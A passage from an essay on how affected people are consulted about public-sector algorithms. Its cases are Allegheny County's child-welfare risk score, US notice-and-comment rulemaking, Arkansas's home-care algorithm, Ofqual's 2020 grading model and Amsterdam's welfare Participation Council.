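The order matters because each step makes it more expensive to turn back. Before the tender, an agency could still spend the money on extra caseworkers. By the time it holds consultation meetings, it has a contract, a team and often a launch date. People can still improve the system then, but anyone who thinks the agency shouldn't build it is asking officials to write off money they have already spent.

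Officials can reasonably reply that nobody can say much about a system that doesn't exist yet. A meeting before the tender would produce general hopes and fears that designers might struggle to use. But an agency could meet people twice, first to discuss the problem it wants to solve and later to show them a design.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, published an unusual amount about how it consulted people on its child-welfare risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

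State law requires hotline staff to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool helps with other reports. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version used more than 100 factors for each child, drawn from 21 sources.

The tool gave every child in the household two scores from 1 to 20. One was for the risk that the child would be placed in foster care within two years if the report was investigated, and the other was for the risk that the child would be reported again within two years if it was not. Staff saw only the highest of all the children's scores. A foster-care score of 18 or more called for a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could override it, and did so in more than a third of cases.

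County staff could already look up these records but used them inconsistently, which was a serious problem. They had not investigated the cases of a quarter of the children whom the model would have flagged. They had investigated 48% of the cases it rated lowest, and only 1% of those investigations led to foster care within two years. Many parents would have welcomed fewer pointless investigations, so families might not have rejected the tool if the county had asked them first.

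### From the tender to the launch

Allegheny County invited bids in 2014. Its *Award Details* dates the contract to 1 September of that year and puts it at $500,000 for nine months' work. The winning team, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, built on an idea first developed in New Zealand.

The contract committed the county to developing a predictive tool but left open which decision it would support. The developers describe that choice in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a packet of eight reports on the project. They write that in mid-2015 "it was decided" that the most promising and ethical use was at the hotline; an alternative was to score every child at birth. This was probably the most important choice for families, because a score at birth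 would have covered parents whom nobody had reported. The developers don't say who made the choice, or whether anyone outside the county argued for it.

The county held six meetings about the project. The first three were for outside stakeholders and funders. The other three were open, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the results and the timetable for implementation. A group that opposed the tool would therefore have been objecting to something the county had already scheduled.

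Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm the county hired to evaluate the launch, reports that the meetings were for advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups". In social services, consumers are usually the people who use the services, so some parents may have attended. The firm doesn't say how many parents attended or quote any of them.

The audience asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and the presenters replied that it would use only data the county already owned. The meetings also discussed whether the tool could preserve or worsen racial and economic disparities. The presenters suggested that, ideally, it would leave staff less room to rely on their own biases. The concern about disparities was reasonable, since by the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had received a score in the high range, compared with 39% of white children.

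Hornby Zeller reports that outsiders found the presentations "encouraging" and "informative", but it interviewed fewer than six of them. One was a family court judge who admitted lacking the knowledge to examine the algorithm but trusted the team. Another worked for a foundation that the county had asked for funding. An outsider pointed out that the presentation had not changed in two years.

Scott Hollander, who was in the audience, gave a more favourable account. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that people at the meetings had taken comments seriously. This is first-hand evidence that the meetings were more than a formality, but Hollander runs KidsVoice, which advocates for children in the welfare system, and their interests can differ from those of parents under investigation.

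### Who reviewed the ethics

The county also commissioned an ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, in spring 2016, a few months before the launch. They concluded that the tool was ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations, and they saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". They argued that staff were already making these decisions with errors and biases of their own, so the tool only had to do better than the staff did.

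This argument depends on the tool's accuracy, and the county later had to correct its published answers, which had overstated how well the first version ranked children by risk. The error came from how the developers split their data. The corrected figure was 70%, on a measure where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The tool could still have been more accurate than unaided staff, but anyone who relied on the earlier answers would have overestimated it.

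Dare and Gambrill also assumed that an investigation is a form of help. They argued that the tool differed from predictive policing because a high score would lead to further inquiry and assistance. Many parents would dispute that description. In about 9% of the cases staff investigated under the first version, the authorities removed at least one child within 90 days.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* calls the review "independent", but the developers' own report lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract. Dare had also written a paper on similar modelling with Vaithianathan in 2012. These ties don't make the reviewers' reasoning wrong, and they did raise difficult questions about consent and stigma, but a parent who distrusted the county would be unlikely to have chosen them.

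The county published a written response to the review. It restricted access to the scores and used the reviewers' suggestions in a three-hour training course for staff. It decided consent was not a relevant concern, because the county already owned the data and hotline staff could already see the data. The packet contains no similar response to objections from the meetings.

The tool went live on 1 August 2016, and the county still uses it. Developing and evaluating the first version cost $1,185,424, including $405,424 for two outside evaluations. The published breakdown has no item for paying families to take part.

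### What families told researchers

The fullest accounts of families' views come from researchers and appeared after the tool's launch. Virginia Eubanks interviewed parents in the county for *Automating Inequality* (2018), which argues that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of bad parenting. The county's database includes records of families who use public clinics, but not of wealthier parents who pay for private therapy.

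*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Much of their discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the child welfare system itself, which suggests that a more accurate score would not have reassured them. This study was not fully independent either, because two of the people who worked on it, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the Allegheny tool.

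In *Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use such tools at all. They ran seven workshops with 35 people who worked in the child welfare system or had experienced it. Participants worried that predictive models would perpetuate existing problems, and suggested alternatives that needed little or no technology. The county's accounts of its own meetings don't mention anyone asking the audience whether agencies should use such tools.

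### What the county says it changed

The county says that feedback from the community meetings influenced the project throughout, but it doesn't give an example. In the packet and the list of questions and answers, it does explain several decisions.

| Decision | When | Reason the county or its developers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Score families at the hotline | Mid-2015 | The most promising, ethical and practical use |
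| Leave race out of the model | Before launch | Including it did not significantly improve accuracy |
| Show scores only to trained hotline staff | Before launch | Consistent with the ethical review |
| Drop the score for repeat reports | December 2018 | Staff feedback, and a weak link to serious abuse |
| Remove data on public benefits | December 2018 | Current records no longer matched the older ones |
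| Add details of the current allegation | December 2018 | Hotline staff asked for it |

Hotline staff appear in the last column, but families do not. The staff got the county to include the current allegation in the model. The county had originally rejected this because staff could weigh the allegation themselves, but it later agreed because including it increased their confidence in the score.

Removing the benefits data partly addressed the complaint about poverty, but the stated reason was technical. Critics may still have had some influence, because officials who have heard a complaint many times may be quicker to drop a troublesome source of data, and they might not record the complaint as a reason.

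The 2018 version changed the design, but only after two years of use on real families. No documented change came from the meetings before launch. The most plausible exception is the choice of the hotline, since the county could have been hearing from outsiders when it made that choice.

The people at the meetings also had no way to hold the county to its reassurances. Presenters had said the county did not intend to use the data in new ways, apart from making the hotline decision more consistent. In 2019 the county announced that it would explore showing the score to managers of investigations, who had never had access to it. Its reason was respectable, since it thought too many high-risk cases were still going without services.

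The county spoke to families more directly about a later system, Hello Baby, which uses official records to identify families and offer them help. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) describes discussions from 2017 onwards with families, peer support workers and others about how comfortable they were with this use of data. These discussions began well before the programme was due to start in 2020, and they show that the county could find families to talk to. The department also claims to have incorporated "all input", which is hard to believe unless everyone agreed.

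Erin Dalton, a county official, presented a list of "Process Non-Negotiables" in APHSA's 2020 webinar for human services agencies, *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2*. "Commitment to Implement" is first on the list, and community engagement is ninth, just before willingness to modify. The list doesn't set the order of the steps, and the commitment may only mean that agencies shouldn't pay for research they will never use. But an agency that has promised to implement a tool will find it difficult to listen to people who say it shouldn't.

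### Whether official records lose the strongest objections

Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that agencies keep only the comments that don't constrain them. They studied 22 documents on the Allegheny tool, facial recognition in Detroit and surveillance oversight in Oakland. An agency can account only for what it records, and it chooses the categories, such as attendance figures and coded feedback, before anyone speaks. A question about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to deploy the system doesn't, and neither does the complaint that it treats poverty as a danger to children. Pandey and Saxena call this the *legibility trap*, drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify what they govern.

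They looked for five things in each document:

- whether people's views appear as quotations, paraphrases or numbers, or not at all
- what the agency calls their contributions, such as "feedback" or "opposition"
- how the agency justifies its decision
- where in the document people's views appear
- what people said elsewhere that the document leaves out.

Pandey did the main coding, using categories refined on the first ten documents, and Saxena independently coded all 22. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed.

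Their example is the county's statement that community engagement "has been a priority" and that it held six meetings. The statement focuses on the county and reduces people's contribution to a number of meetings, without saying what anyone said at them. This criticism is fair and applies to most of what the county published about the meetings.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Pandey and Saxena write that affected families do not appear as participants in any of the documents, but Hornby Zeller's evaluation, one of the 22 documents, mentions consumer groups. They also describe the meetings as about data ownership, but the next paragraph of that evaluation reports the discussion of racial and economic disparities. The official record therefore includes at least one awkward objection, along with a reassuring answer.

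To find what a record omits, researchers need another account to compare it with. Pandey and Saxena say they included one document by a community group for each site, but all eight of the Allegheny documents they list come from the county or its contractors. For the missing objection about poverty, they rely on workshops by Brown and colleagues, whose results were published three years after the launch. The workshops can show that families held this view, but not that anyone raised it at a county meeting and officials left it out of the record.

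Documents also can't show influence that nobody wrote down. A judge might have persuaded an official over lunch, or an advocate's question might have led officials to drop the idea of scoring newborns. Pandey and Saxena say their claim is about the language of official records, and this objection doesn't apply to a claim of that kind. But they also write that agencies deploy systems "largely unchanged" after consulting people, and that claim needs evidence about the systems themselves.

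Three hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is. Pandey and Saxena chose them to illustrate different versions of it, and they reply that such cases don't have to be representative. The cases are enough to show that the problem is possible. Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single public system where co-design gave a community real control without any outside legal authority, and they found none in the literature they reviewed.

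They also argue that repeatedly asking people to testify and then not answering them is a harm in itself, because it wears down their ability to take part in politics. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly one Detroit organiser's description of being "beyond exhausted".

Their most practical recommendation is that agencies should publish dissent, including demands not to deploy a system, and it doesn't depend on the whole theory. An independent note-taker, like the rapporteur in the British design for medical images, would make this more reliable.

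### When consultation becomes participation washing

Mushkani and colleagues explain that critics use the term *participation washing* for inviting people to take part without giving them real decision-making power or following up on what they say. Mushkani describes a related concern, that communities supply data or legitimacy and get little in return.

Taken literally, the first definition covers nearly every consultation, so the charge is more useful against an organisation that claims people had more influence than it can document. It could be made against Allegheny County, which says the meetings shaped the tool but doesn't identify anything they changed. The county may be making that claim in good faith, since officials who sat through six meetings may remember learning from them.

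### Letting people set the rules

In co-design, affected people help to set a system's rules. One early example also comes from Pittsburgh, where volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue deliver surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. For each donation, someone has to choose between, say, a nearby pantry and one that has waited longer and is in a poorer area. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to design an algorithm for this choice.

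1. Each participant looked at pairs of possible recipients, which differed in distance, local poverty and other respects, and chose which should get the food.
2. Software used these choices to build a model of the participant's priorities. Participants could also write their own rules, then pick the version that represented them better.
3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients and gave them points. With three recipients, for example, first place would earn two points, second place one and last place none.
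4. The system added up the points, counting some groups' votes more than others', and recommended the recipients with the highest totals.

Participants also said how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight. In tests, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the charity's existing practice. Participants felt that their models reflected their beliefs, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions.

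These participants had far more influence over the design than anyone at the Allegheny meetings is known to have had. But the charity still decided whether to use the algorithm, and the recipient organisations stood in for the people who would eat the food. And because the project was for a charity, it isn't the public-sector counterexample Pandey and Saxena were looking for.

The method would be harder to use in child protection. Everyone involved in the food project wanted the food delivered, so they only had to agree on where it should go. A parent asked which of two imaginary families the county should investigate might want to answer "neither", or to say that the county shouldn't score families at all. Comparing pairs can show how people would weigh one factor against another, but it doesn't let them give either of those answers.

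### Who decides in participatory projects

Few projects give participants this much influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed some 80 papers. According to Pandey and Saxena's summary of the results, most projects were consultative, treating communities as sources of information or as proxies without giving them any control.

Mushkani's 2026 catalogue of 131 projects looks more encouraging. It classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, together two-thirds of the total. The difference is probably due mostly to how Mushkani selected the projects.

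Even in this favourable sample, people helped oversee the software more often than they helped build it. They took part in governance in 72 projects, in evaluation in 57 and in model training in only 16. Mushkani relied on public documents and gave the evidence for 25 projects the lowest of three grades. The published counts show where people took part, but not how often they changed a decision or stopped a system.

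AI companies also ask the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. Participants in such exercises give their views on how a model should behave, but the company still decides whether to release it. Mushkani and colleagues put arrangements led by private organisations on the second-lowest of their four levels of participation, because the company owns the process and chooses how much of the public's input to use.

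## Notice and comment on algorithms treated as rules

Allegheny County could choose which objections to its risk score to answer. But an American agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, take written comments and answer the important ones, and a court can throw the rule out if it doesn't. People affected by an algorithm can use this procedure, called notice and comment, if they can persuade a judge that the algorithm is a rule.

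### Hearings for a few people and rules for many

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), landowners challenged a charge for paving a street. Denver had divided the cost according to how much it thought each property benefited, and had let the owners object in writing. The Supreme Court held that they were also entitled to a hearing where they could argue their case and, if necessary, offer proof.

Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a company also sought a hearing, this time over an order raising the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and lost. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it, and that their protection is their power, as voters, over the people who make the rules.

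Someone whose benefit an algorithm has cut is in both positions. The assessor's record of their health is about them alone, and they can dispute it at a hearing. But the agency decided once, for everybody, how much help each set of answers leads to. That decision resembles the 40% increase, because a claimant can't change it by describing their own circumstances.

The US Social Security system adopted a paper version of such an algorithm in 1978. Officials had to use its tables, nicknamed the grid, to decide whether a claimant was disabled, based on the person's physical capacity, age, education and work experience. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the grid against a challenge from a former hotel maid with a bad back. Claimants could still contest what the agency said about their own abilities, but they could no longer demand fresh evidence about whether suitable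 jobs existed, because the agency had settled that question in a public rulemaking. A comment period can therefore also disadvantage affected people, who may lose the chance to challenge the general rule later in their own cases.

### How the procedure works

The federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and later court decisions set out these steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice containing the proposed rule or a description of the subjects it covers.
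2. It discloses the important studies and data behind the proposal.
3. Anyone may send written comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and explains its reasons.
5. It publishes the final rule, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. If the final version is one that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal, the agency must ask for comments again.
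6. People the rule harms can sue, and a judge can set the rule aside.

A comment is significant if it raises a point that could give the agency a reason to change the rule. A comment that the agency's formula ignores amputations would probably qualify, but one that only calls the rule cruel probably wouldn't. The agency can reject the point if it reasonably explains why. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out.

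Courts have also applied these requirements to statistical models. The federal agency for truck safety used a model of crash risk to justify letting truckers drive 11 hours a day, but it didn't reveal the model's methods in time for anyone to comment on them. The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the 11-hour limit, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2007. The ruling gave Public Citizen a second chance to argue, which is usually all a procedural victory provides. Within months the agency reinstated the limit through an interim rule, took comments and then kept it.

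This is still a stronger duty to respond than anything in Canada's directive or the GDPR, since a court can enforce it. The public's power to stop a rule is more limited, because judges can suspend a rule that the agency adopted improperly or can't justify, but they can't reject one simply because most commenters opposed it.

### Code that changes policy

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automation had broken down the division between hearings and rulemaking. Hearings allow focused argument about one person, and rulemaking allows broad participation, so each makes up for what the other lacks. An automated system makes policy and decides individual cases at the same time, and agencies can end up following neither procedure.

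Problems often start when programmers translate law into code. Laws are written for people, who can cope with vague words and unstated exceptions, but a computer needs exact instructions. Programmers make policy choices when they fill the gaps, and they may not realise it. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, launched in 2004, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of financial limits that were not in the law and that nobody had been able to comment on.

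Citron wanted agencies to publish their code, test it against sample cases and stop automating policies that had never gone through public rulemaking. Publication would have helped in Colorado, where an expert could have compared the code with the law. It is less useful for a model trained on old records, because there may be no readable instructions to compare with the law. People commenting on such a model need separate test results for each kind of person it will be used on.

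Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies have authority because of their expertise and ability to adapt, and that they can give up both by automating. Losing expertise also affects comments, because an official who doesn't understand a vendor's model can forward an objection to the vendor but will struggle to judge the reply.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas Medicaid pays for carers who help disabled people get out of bed, wash and eat. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using an algorithm to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. A nurse still interviewed each person, but software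 sorted them into a "resource utilization group", which determined their hours.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They claimed that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the resulting Supreme Court decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. People had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatment, according to Midpage (2017), an automated digest of the same case. The 43% is an average for people who sued because they had lost care, not for all the roughly 8,800 people in the programme.

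Arkansas, like the federal government, requires agencies to give notice of the rules they propose, so the recipients could challenge the algorithm without proving that it was inaccurate. The department had published a notice about the merger in late 2015, but the recipients said it left out the new way of allocating hours. The department argued that it had substantially complied with the requirement and that recipients knew about the change anyway.

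In February 2017 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours. The state Supreme Court upheld the order that November. It agreed that the harm could not be repaired later and that the plaintiffs would probably win their claim about the missing notice. It also held that they didn't have to exhaust the department's own appeals first, which is valuable because those appeals deal with one person's hours at a time.

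But the order protected only the plaintiffs. Everyone else remained under the algorithm until 14 May 2018, when Griffen ruled that the notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change and banned the algorithm for all recipients until the department adopted it properly. By then it had been in use for more than two years.

That week the department tried to keep the algorithm running by issuing an emergency rule, which it could do without notifying the public first. Griffen blocked the emergency rule and held the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018). State law allows emergency rules for up to 120 days (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). In 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. Chief Justice Kemp dissented, saying the department "appears to have circumvented" the May ruling (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt-of-court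 order*).

A federal Medicaid official told the department that it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion, according to the newspaper's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. No other method had federal approval, though Kemp's dissent pointed out that the department had not shown that it ever asked for one. A court can stop a rule much more easily than it can supply a replacement, and people who need help every morning can't wait months while officials find one.

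The department then proposed the same algorithm again, this time with proper notice. Disabled recipients testified that it had left them with too little care, and two legislative committees on public health recommended against it, but a legislative subcommittee let it proceed. The subcommittee's chairman, Kim Hammer, told the recipients that the algorithm "is not the system we want" and credited their "intense pressure", the newspaper reported in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The delayed hearing did not change the rule, but it probably helped end the algorithm's use sooner.

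In 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with a new assessment system that also used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the patients' lawyers, reports that the new system found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care. For many of them, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. One woman's help fell from 33 hours a week to 24, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. According to the federal court's opinion in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), Ginger Elder received a termination notice in March 2019 and did not get a new care plan, for about 30 hours a week, until June 2020. Elder and two others later received the $460,000 settlement. All three had appealed immediately but still went without care for several months, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home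 care* (2023).

The lawsuit got a system suspended, which few procedures in this field have done, but it didn't secure better care for the group as a whole. The legal complaint was about missing notice, so the court's remedy was proper notice, which didn't require the state to pay for more hours of care.

A comment period in 2015 might also have missed one of the worst problems. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher 2018, The Verge) reported that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. An expert found the error during the litigation. Recipients could have told the department that a cut from 56 hours to 32 would be dangerous, but they couldn't have found a coding error by reading a description of the method.

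### Exam grades in England

Pupils in England had a much better opportunity to comment on an algorithm, but this did not protect them. The government cancelled the 2020 summer exams because of Covid-19 and asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades. Teachers would submit a grade for each pupil and rank the pupils in each subject. Exam boards would then use a statistical model to adjust the grades.

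The model estimated the spread of grades a school should get in a subject from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. An outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could be ranked first and still miss the top grade, because the school's estimated spread didn't include one. Very small groups had too little data for this, so their results relied more on the grades teachers had given, which helped many private schools.

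Ofqual consulted from 15 to 29 April 2020 and received 12,623 responses on the standard form, according to its analysis, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020). Parents and carers sent 4,325 and teachers sent 3,849. Only 1,939, or about 15%, came from students, and some of those students were too young to be taking exams that summer.

Respondents knew quite a lot about Ofqual's approach. Camden's *Ofqual seeks views on plans for teachers to estimate GCSE and A-level*, in FE Week, reported that the regulator had named the three kinds of evidence it would use. Schools Week reported its warning that, under its preferred approach, final grades would "more often differ" from those schools submitted. But respondents couldn't see the formula, how accurate it was, or how it would affect a particular school. Ofqual could not have shown them all of this in April,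 because it was still testing models and schools had not yet sent in their grades.

They still found the main weakness. Many warned that pupils at improving schools would be marked down because of results from earlier years. One detailed response, *Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (2025), which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released five years later, used Ofqual's figures. In GCSE English language, only about a third of schools had a 2019 pass rate within 2.5 percentage points of the year before, and in a few schools the rate had moved by more than 20 points. The response argued that no statistical method could tell a school that had really improved from one that had marked generously. It predicted that pupils from deprived areas would suffer most, because their schools tend to be less stable. An academy chain, a group of state schools under one management, probably wrote the response, since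 Ofqual's analysis quotes an almost identical sentence from one.

Ofqual published its decisions under the same title in May. It acknowledged that the model could not identify pupils who would have done better than the statistics predicted. But it maintained that most larger schools' results changed little from year to year, and that trusting teachers more would reward schools that had inflated their grades. Disappointed pupils could sit an exam in the autumn. This was a poor remedy, according to the earlier response, because the new grade would come too late for a university place that year.

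Ofqual kept most of its proposals and made small changes to the design. It moved transparency to the bottom of its list of aims, after respondents said fairness mattered more, and promised to rely on past results only where that made grades more accurate. It also required schools to let pupils challenge a refusal to appeal on their behalf. On the central question, 54% of those who answered supported relying on schools' past results and 33% opposed it, so a vote would have approved the model. But Ofqual also kept its plan to rule out appeals about a school's procedures, which 45% opposed and only 38% supported.

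Ofqual told Parliament's Education Committee that on 21 July it had published a package explaining how it was producing the results. The committee had asked for the full model so that outsiders could examine it, but Ofqual refused to release it before results day, partly because it wanted all pupils to learn their grades together. Ofqual had a better reason for secrecy in the spring, when schools might have adjusted their grades to suit the formula, but schools had already submitted those grades by July.

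When results came out on 13 August, exam boards had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. After protests, Ofqual announced on 17 August that pupils would receive their schools' grades instead. *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (Halfon, 2020), a letter from the committee's chair to the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, put the model's average predictive accuracy at around 60%. Halfon also noted that Jon Coles, a former senior education official, had warned ministers in July that hundreds of thousands of results could be wrong. Coles told the Covid inquiry that Williamson replied that "it's too late now to do anything about it". Williamson did not remember saying so, Tes reported.

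The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that all four UK nations had to abandon similar models. It judged that the regulators had tested public acceptance of the process more than acceptance of its effects on individuals, and had not fully communicated their models' limits. The office had also supported keeping the models secret until results day. In the regulators' defence, it reported that attainment gaps between groups had not widened, despite what people believed in August.

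Respondents to the consultation accurately warned officials four months early, and officials answered them in public. They went ahead because they thought the alternatives were worse and ministers had told them to keep grades in line with previous years. They withdrew the algorithm only after it had been used and hundreds of thousands of families could see the grades. If officials had run a trial in July on the schools' actual submissions and shown how many pupils would drop by two grades or more, the public would have had specific results to argue about while there was still time to change course.

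### How often comments change a rule

Researchers usually measure the influence of comments by comparing proposed and final rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) did this for over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and concluded that comments often change policy.

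Businesses also comment far more than public interest groups. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry supplied about 81% of the comments on an average rule, and public interest groups about 4%. Industry also had much more informal contact with officials before a rule was proposed, when the draft was easiest to change.

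Cuéllar (2005), in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, looked at three rules that drew comments from ordinary people. Many of these comments raised concerns that the agency was legally required to consider. But ordinary people's comments were less sophisticated, and agencies were more likely to accept suggestions from sophisticated comments, which cited the law, gave evidence or proposed specific wording.

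None of these studies is about algorithms used on benefit claimants, and a change that matches a comment may have had another cause. The studies also don't cover any influence on a rule before it was proposed. Still, they suggest that home-care recipients writing on their own would have had little chance of changing the rule. A legal aid office or disability organisation could turn their experience into the kind of comment that officials must answer, if it learned of the proposal in time.

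### Comments written by software

Mass comments were a problem before generative AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal plan to repeal internet regulations were fake. Many used real people's names without permission.

Language models make such campaigns harder to spot because the comments no longer look alike. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, described using a model that was primitive by today's standards to generate 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the proposal. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew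 them.

An air quality agency in southern California received over 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and its board narrowly rejected the plan in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the campaign against the plan had used an AI-powered advocacy platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed commenters, some said they had not written anything. It's impossible to know whether the board would have voted differently without the campaign.

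Federal agencies are less exposed to this, at least in theory, because they must weigh arguments but need not count the comments on each side. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the flood?* that the Environmental Protection Agency responded less to mass campaigns than to other comments. Large numbers of varied, plausible comments could be harder to manage, because staff must check each one for a new point. The same software could help a home-care recipient write the sort of detailed comment that Cuéllar found more persuasive. Officials who discount comments that read too smoothly, because they suspect AI, would hurt those people most.

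### Ways around the procedure

Many algorithms never go through a comment period. The federal Act exempts matters relating to public contracts, grants and benefits. An agency that buys a fraud-scoring tool can treat it as a purchase, and the public then learns about it from a contract notice, if at all. The federal health department waived this exemption in 1971 but reclaimed it in March 2025. A separate law requires the department to invite comments on many rules for Medicare, the health programme for older people, but other benefits have less protection.

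Guidance and internal procedures are also exempt from notice and comment. An agency can say that a score only advises its staff, who may ignore it. Courts ask whether a policy is binding in practice, but that can be hard to establish. Allegheny's supervisors overrode more than a third of "mandatory" investigations, which would help the county argue that the score was only advice. Agencies can also skip comments for "good cause", such as an emergency. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them for comment. The comment periods that Reisman and colleagues proposed would avoid some of these disputes, because they would apply to automated systems whether or not a court considered those systems rules.

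Trade secrecy can make a comment period almost useless. Idaho at first refused to explain its home-care budget formula, claiming it was a trade secret, and recipients had to go to court to see it. The obvious compromise is to give experts confidential access. They may improve the model, but they can't tell the people it affects what to object to. The two sides may also fail to agree on terms. Halfon reports that this happened after the Royal Statistical Society offered to help Ofqual on 9 April 2020, because the regulator was concerned about confidentiality.

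An algorithm may also change after it has been approved. A federal agency must normally amend a rule by the same procedure it used to adopt it, but if the rule requires only "a validated assessment tool", the agency can replace the tool without amending the rule. Federal law already addresses this problem for technical standards, such as building codes, that private bodies write and revise. A federal rule can adopt such a standard by reference, but only in the edition the agency names, and later editions don't apply until the agency approves them. Benefits agencies could name the version of their algorithm in the same way. They would need an exception for urgent repairs, which could be limited to changes that don't reduce anyone's care.

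## Advisory councils of the people affected

People who answered Ofqual's consultation on exam grades had two weeks to respond and no further role once it closed. On a permanent advisory council, a few of the affected people serve for years, learn how the agency works and can return to a subject when the plan changes.

Amsterdam already had such a council for people on welfare when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. Dutch law requires municipalities to let recipients or their representatives advise on policy at an early stage. Amsterdam's by-law, the *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), set up a Participation Council of up to 15 members for this purpose. At least a third of the seats were for recipients themselves, and the others were for organisations such as trade unions and claimants' groups. Recipients therefore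 had proxies, as families did in Allegheny County, but also had seats of their own.

The council could advise on welfare policy whether or not officials had asked. The head of the welfare department had to keep it informed in good time and meet it every two months, normally in public, and a third of the members could call extra meetings. The city gave members an expenses allowance, not a wage, and provided money for training and an official to act as secretary. The by-law also required the city to make sure that recipients did not suffer as clients for serving on the council, an important protection for people whose income depends on the officials they criticise.

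When the city asked for advice, the council had four weeks to give it and could extend the deadline once by up to four more weeks. The city's executive then had to consider the advice explicitly, but the by-law did not require it to follow the advice or publish a reply. Unlike some works councils, the council could not withhold consent.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

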